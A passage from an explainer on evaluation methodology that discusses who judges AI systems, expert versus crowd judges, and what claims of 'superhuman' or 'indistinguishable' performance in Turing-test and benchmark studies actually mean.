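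In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave some information about recruitment for 90% of tasks, but mentioned training for only 19% and language proficiency for 24%. They described judges less fully for tasks meant to evaluate a model than for tasks meant to build a dataset. Reporting improved over the period, but did not clearly jump after a major group of conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill in such checklists themselves and reviewers rarely verify them.

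### When experts are worth the cost

Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that labelling 72 tasks by hand cost about €6,300 in staff time, or €88 per task. Gemini processed the full set for €8,300, about €3 per task, but the researchers needed the human labels to check its output. Model ratings can also reduce, but not eliminate, the human reviews a study needs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows that this works even when the model predicts human ratings only modestly well. In the simplest case, a correlation of 0.5 between model and human ratings reduces the number of reviews needed by about a quarter.

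Whether to pay for experts depends first on whose opinion the study is meant to measure. If it is the general public's, experts cost more and may give the wrong answer. If it is experts', suppose that a crowdworker's judgment costs $1, an expert's costs $10, and the budget is $1,800. That would pay for either the 100-judge study described above with crowdworkers, which has a standard error of 2.0 points, or ten experts judging 18 items each, with a standard error of about 5.9 points if experts vary as much as crowdworkers do.

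The crowd's estimate is more precise, but it is biased by the difference between the two pools. By this calculation, the experts give the better estimate once that difference exceeds about 5.6 points. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts and general readers differed by 12 to 43 points on writing quality, so experts would have been worth the money. In the larger dataset that Jha analysed, switching pools changed each model's win rate by at most 2.8 points, so crowdworkers would have been the better choice for average scores, though not for verdicts on individual items.

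Researchers rarely know the gap between two pools of judges in advance, and a small pilot can detect only a large one. With ten judges from each pool, differences among the judges alone would give the estimated gap a standard error of 6.7 points. That is precise enough to detect a 43-point gap but not a 6-point one.

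## What a claim of human-level or superhuman performance can mean

A study can choose its judges well and still have a headline that omits them. The word "superhuman" can also mean many things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses it for language models that beat the average human accuracy on a benchmark, a standard that roughly half of all people would also meet.

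In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort the comparison allowed. When human judges decide the score, readers also need to know who the judges were.

### What "indistinguishable" can mean

Suppose a newspaper reports that people can't tell a chatbot's messages from a person's. That could mean any of four things:

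| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Average judge | Members of a named group are right no more than 50% of the time on average |
| Most judges | More than half of the group's members do no better than guessing |
| Best judges | Even the group's best members do no better than guessing after practice |
| Any observer | No person or machine can do better than guessing |

A claim that no observer can beat guessing includes the best judges. If they can't beat guessing, nobody else in the group can, and the group's average can't exceed 50%. This holds if everyone faces the same kind of conversation, practice doesn't make judges worse, and the "best" judges really are the best at this task. The last condition can easily fail, because skill at spotting last year's model may not carry over to this year's.

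The reasoning doesn't work in the other direction, and a claim about the average judge and a claim about most judges don't imply each other. Suppose nine judges in ten guess and the tenth is always right. Most judges can't tell the difference, but the group is right 55% of the time. Now suppose 60% of judges are right 70% of the time, and a false clue misleads the rest, who are right only 20% of the time. The average is 50%, yet every judge is responding to a real difference.

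Turing used both kinds of standard. His 1950 forecast was about an average interrogator's chance of identifying the machine correctly. In the 1952 radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the single interrogator with a jury, and the machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of it.

A win rate well above 50% also complicates a claim of indistinguishability. Reversing the interrogators' choices would have correctly identified GPT-4.5 with its persona 73% of the time, so something set the model apart from real people. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this might count as failing the test, but reply that two real people would not necessarily tie either, because one may seem more human. A fairer standard might be that the gap between machine and person is no larger than the usual gap between two people, which researchers could measure by running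 games with two human witnesses.

Testing can't prove that no observer could tell AI from human output, because a better observer may always turn up, but one reliable detector is enough to refute the claim. The best machine readers have already refuted it for ordinary AI text. But adding machines to the panel doesn't automatically make a test stricter. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts of Turing tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human readers. All of them were less accurate than the interrogators who had held the conversations, and their overall accuracy was below chance.

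### What "better than humans" can mean

The human comparators also range from an average person to a professional, the best individual, or a team. A system that beats the best individual in a study has beaten everyone else in it, if they all did the same tasks under the same conditions. Beating one of the other comparators is a less reliable sign that a system would beat those that seem weaker. For example, a system that beats professionals may not beat amateurs, since the paid canvassers in the persuasion experiments did no better than the selected laypeople.

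The best human's score depends heavily on how many people the researchers tested. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of ten people will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The uncertainty around a maximum is also hard to calculate, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* notes. Its proposed profile of a system's abilities therefore uses the 99th percentile of the human sample as a high standard.

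An AI can outperform every member of a team and still lose to the team. Suppose three people each solve 60% of a set of problems, their successes are independent, and they recognise a correct solution when one of them finds it. Together they will solve about 94%. An AI that solved 80% would beat each of them but lose to the team. But a team can outvote its best member when that member is right, so an AI that beats a team may still lose to someone in it. A fair comparison should also mention how many copies of the AI worked on each problem.

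Comparisons across several skills have a less obvious trap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and treats a system that scores above the human median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately. But the people it beats at memory may not be the people it beats at reasoning. If the faculties were unrelated, a system just above the median on each would beat only about one person in 1,000 on all ten:

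(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share of people the system beats on all ten faculties would be higher, though still no more than about half. The 99th percentile is a much safer standard. At most 1% of people can outdo a system at that level on any one faculty, so it beats at least 90% of people on all ten.

Then there is the question of whose average to use. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that many human baselines come from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or the researchers' own collaborators. They want to measure difficulty against the whole world's population:

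difficulty = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of people in the world who would succeed, and B is the factor by which that share falls each time difficulty rises by 1. If B is 10, a question that 10% of people could answer has a difficulty of 1, and a question that 1% could answer has a difficulty of 2.

Such a scale would give "above human level" a fixed meaning. But nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues had language models estimate p from the results of existing tests and the demographics of the people who took them. The best method's errors were low when predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, but going from a sample of schoolchildren to all of humanity is a much larger extrapolation.

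Some evaluations deliberately compare AI with a narrow group of people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR timed skilled professionals on software tasks so that it could compare AI agents' success with how long people need. The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A "ten-hour task" is therefore ten hours' work for someone like them, and a beginner might never finish it. Even the professionals succeeded in just 286 of 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks.

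### The case for expert judges

The dispute over whether experts or ordinary people should judge a Turing test resembles a debate in *On Academic Scepticism*, by the Roman writer Cicero, about whether two different things can ever be indistinguishable. One speaker, Lucullus, says that eggs look identical to most of us, but that chicken farmers on the island of Delos could tell them apart.

A "diligent Turing test" would apply this lesson to AI. To find out whether anyone can tell people and machines apart, researchers should recruit the equivalent of chicken farmers, people who know AI well. They would encourage these judges to study the subject beforehand and give them feedback so that they improve.

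Supporters of the diligent test argue for it with a thought experiment. Every government bans changes to today's models but lets the public keep using them, and researchers repeat the same Turing test every year. As people learn the models' habits, the win rates should fall. A machine that passed only in the first year would have owed its success to inexperienced judges. In a second version, only AI researchers may use the models. If a machine fools everyone except them, supporters would say that it has failed.

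As an argument about indistinguishability, this is sound, because one group that reliably spots the machine is enough to show that a difference exists.

The evidence is mixed on whether win rates would fall. Practice with feedback helped Czech readers recognise AI text, and people who edit such text for a living can be very good at it. But in live conversations, Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and experience with chatbots.

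LLaMa is the closest thing to a frozen model in their data, and it did nine points worse with Prolific workers in the later, longer test. The extra time or chance could explain the drop, so it is very weak support for the prediction.

Some interrogators took ELIZA's rudeness as a sign of a person, so experience with polite modern chatbots may make an older machine harder to recognise. This suggests that general familiarity with AI is not enough to identify every machine. It doesn't refute the thought experiment, in which people keep using the same models that they later have to identify.

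Win rates would also fall if witnesses became easier to recognise as human, even if the judges had learned nothing. Brian Christian, who once served as a human witness in a Turing test competition, hoped that people would respond to a machine's first victory by coming back the next year "more human than ever". A drop from 73% to 50% would mean that GPT-4.5 had become harder to tell from a person, because judges who saw no difference between the two would choose it about half the time.

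Cicero replied to Lucullus that some things may be indistinguishable to every expert. If someone stamps a hundred wax seals with one ring, even the ring-maker may be unable to tell them apart. Practice can't reveal a difference that isn't there, so a machine could in principle pass a diligent test.

It is less obvious who the experts are. In *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, Ball argues that people who build these machines can still be fooled by them, and describes San Francisco as home to some of the most gullible people around. This is polemic rather than measurement, but the AI experts Zhang and colleagues tested were only somewhat better than other judges, which is another reason to select judges with a qualifying test.

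### The case for ordinary judges

Cicero also objected that a skill few people can acquire is poor evidence for the reliability of ordinary sight and hearing. A similar objection applies to using expert judges today, since chatbots mostly deceive and persuade ordinary people. In a UC San Diego article, Jones warns that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human. To estimate how many people a fraudulent chatbot could fool, researchers need judges who resemble its likely victims, because a panel of experts would make the danger look too small.

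Even with ordinary judges, a Turing test may understate how often a machine would pass as human in everyday life, because the judges know that one witness is a machine and are trying to identify it. Someone who gets a friendly message from a stranger may never consider that a machine could have written it.

The most perceptive people can also matter more than the average victim. Suppose a chatbot tries to deceive 1,000 people, and one person in 100 would recognise the deception and report it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If somebody acts on the reports, the most perceptive 1% could stop a deception that works on everyone else.

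Supporters of ordinary judges can also cite Turing's remarks about average, non-expert interrogators. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, in HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend*, compares them to a trial jury. According to IEEE Spectrum, Turing's basic message was that we shouldn't hold computers to a higher standard than people, and everyday interaction is enough to convince us that other people think.

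Turing mentions the average interrogator in a forecast rather than in the rules of his test. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a continuing debate about whether that forecast sets the pass mark. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, reads the test as a thought experiment and connects the forecast to Turing's expectation that educated people would one day speak of thinking machines without being contradicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that even if the forecast came true, whether the machine thinks would remain a separate question.

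Turing's wording doesn't clearly identify a group of judges today, because an ordinary chatbot user has probably talked to more machines than any expert had in 1952. His authority may settle what should be called a Turing test, but not which judges are best for studying fraud or detection.

Non-experts are not always lenient. The New Zealand interrogators were not experts, yet they almost always identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this result that claims of machines passing the test are premature, but the result can't show that a different model failed with different judges.

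The remaining argument for ordinary judges is that there is no clear point at which a judge is "skilled enough". Whenever a machine passes, a critic can ask for better judges, longer conversations or more tools. The philosopher Ned Block raises a related problem in *The mind as the software of the brain*, where he argues that if the test is supposed to define intelligence, requiring a judge who is "good at thinking" makes the definition circular. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he also says that judges may discriminate so well that they recognise an intelligent machine as a machine and fail it for that reason alone.

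Block's objections are serious for defining intelligence but less so for measuring detection. Researchers can set the required skill in advance, for example by admitting only judges who identified an earlier model 90% of the time after ten hours of practice. Skill at chess has no upper limit, yet beating a player with a given rating still has a clear meaning. "Ordinary" is no more precise than "skilled" until researchers name a group. Students and Prolific workers are both ordinary, but LLaMa's results with the two groups were quite different.

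### Usefulness and taste

Expert judges provide a stricter test of whether an AI is indistinguishable from humans, because a single person who can reliably spot the machine disproves the claim. Testing whether an AI is useful also requires the people it is meant to help. If an AI explains a tenancy agreement, for example, a lawyer is the better judge of accuracy but may approve an explanation that the tenant can't follow. The tenant may like a clear explanation that is wrong, so only the tenant's actions can show whether it helped. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* likewise warns that tests of general abilities can't replace tests of the work that a system will actually do.

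On matters of taste, no group of judges is simply right. Experts in creative writing preferred human prose to GPT-4o's until researchers fine-tuned the model, while general readers preferred the AI's prose both before and after. A publisher of popular fiction could reasonably care more about the general readers' preference, and the jury of a literary prize more about the experts'.

Experts would have a stronger claim to speak for everyone if general readers came to agree with them as they read more. Researchers could test this by asking the same general readers to compare human and AI stories before and after reading fifty more of each. If their preferences moved towards the experts', less exposure would partly explain the original gap. If not, the two groups probably have different tastes.

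### Three public claims rewritten

The title of the Finnish study by Segersven and Henttonen announces that a large language model "passes the Turing Test in Finland". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) has a chart with the heading "AI crossed the expert baseline", which covers medical diagnosis and graduate-level science. Here are the three claims with their judges, comparators and conditions:

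| Public claim | Fuller version |
|---|---|
| A language model passes the Turing test in Finland | In 36 games in Finnish, judges identified ChatGPT 5.2 correctly 17 times, were wrong 16 times and were undecided three times |
| AI crossed the expert baseline in diagnosis | On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, an AI system beat generalist physicians who could not search for information, according to a vendor's preprint |
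| AI crossed the expert baseline in graduate-level science | In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on a set of science questions called GPQA, on which experts in the relevant fields average about 70% |

The Finnish model met the criterion the researchers registered in advance. But the judges who reached a decision were right 52% of the time, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 68%. The judges' assessments during the games were no better than their final ones, with 66 correct, 70 wrong and 42 undecided.

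In the diagnosis claim, "expert" means a generalist. The comparison doesn't show how the AI would do against specialists in each disease, or against doctors who can look things up as they normally would.

Testing the science claim doesn't require human judges, because the questions have an answer key, but the claim does depend on which experts o3 is compared with. The 70% figure from Romero and colleagues is an average, so some experts may do much better. A group could too, by majority vote. If seven experts were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right on about 87% of questions, which is level with o3. Real experts would gain less from voting because they tend to find the same questions hard.
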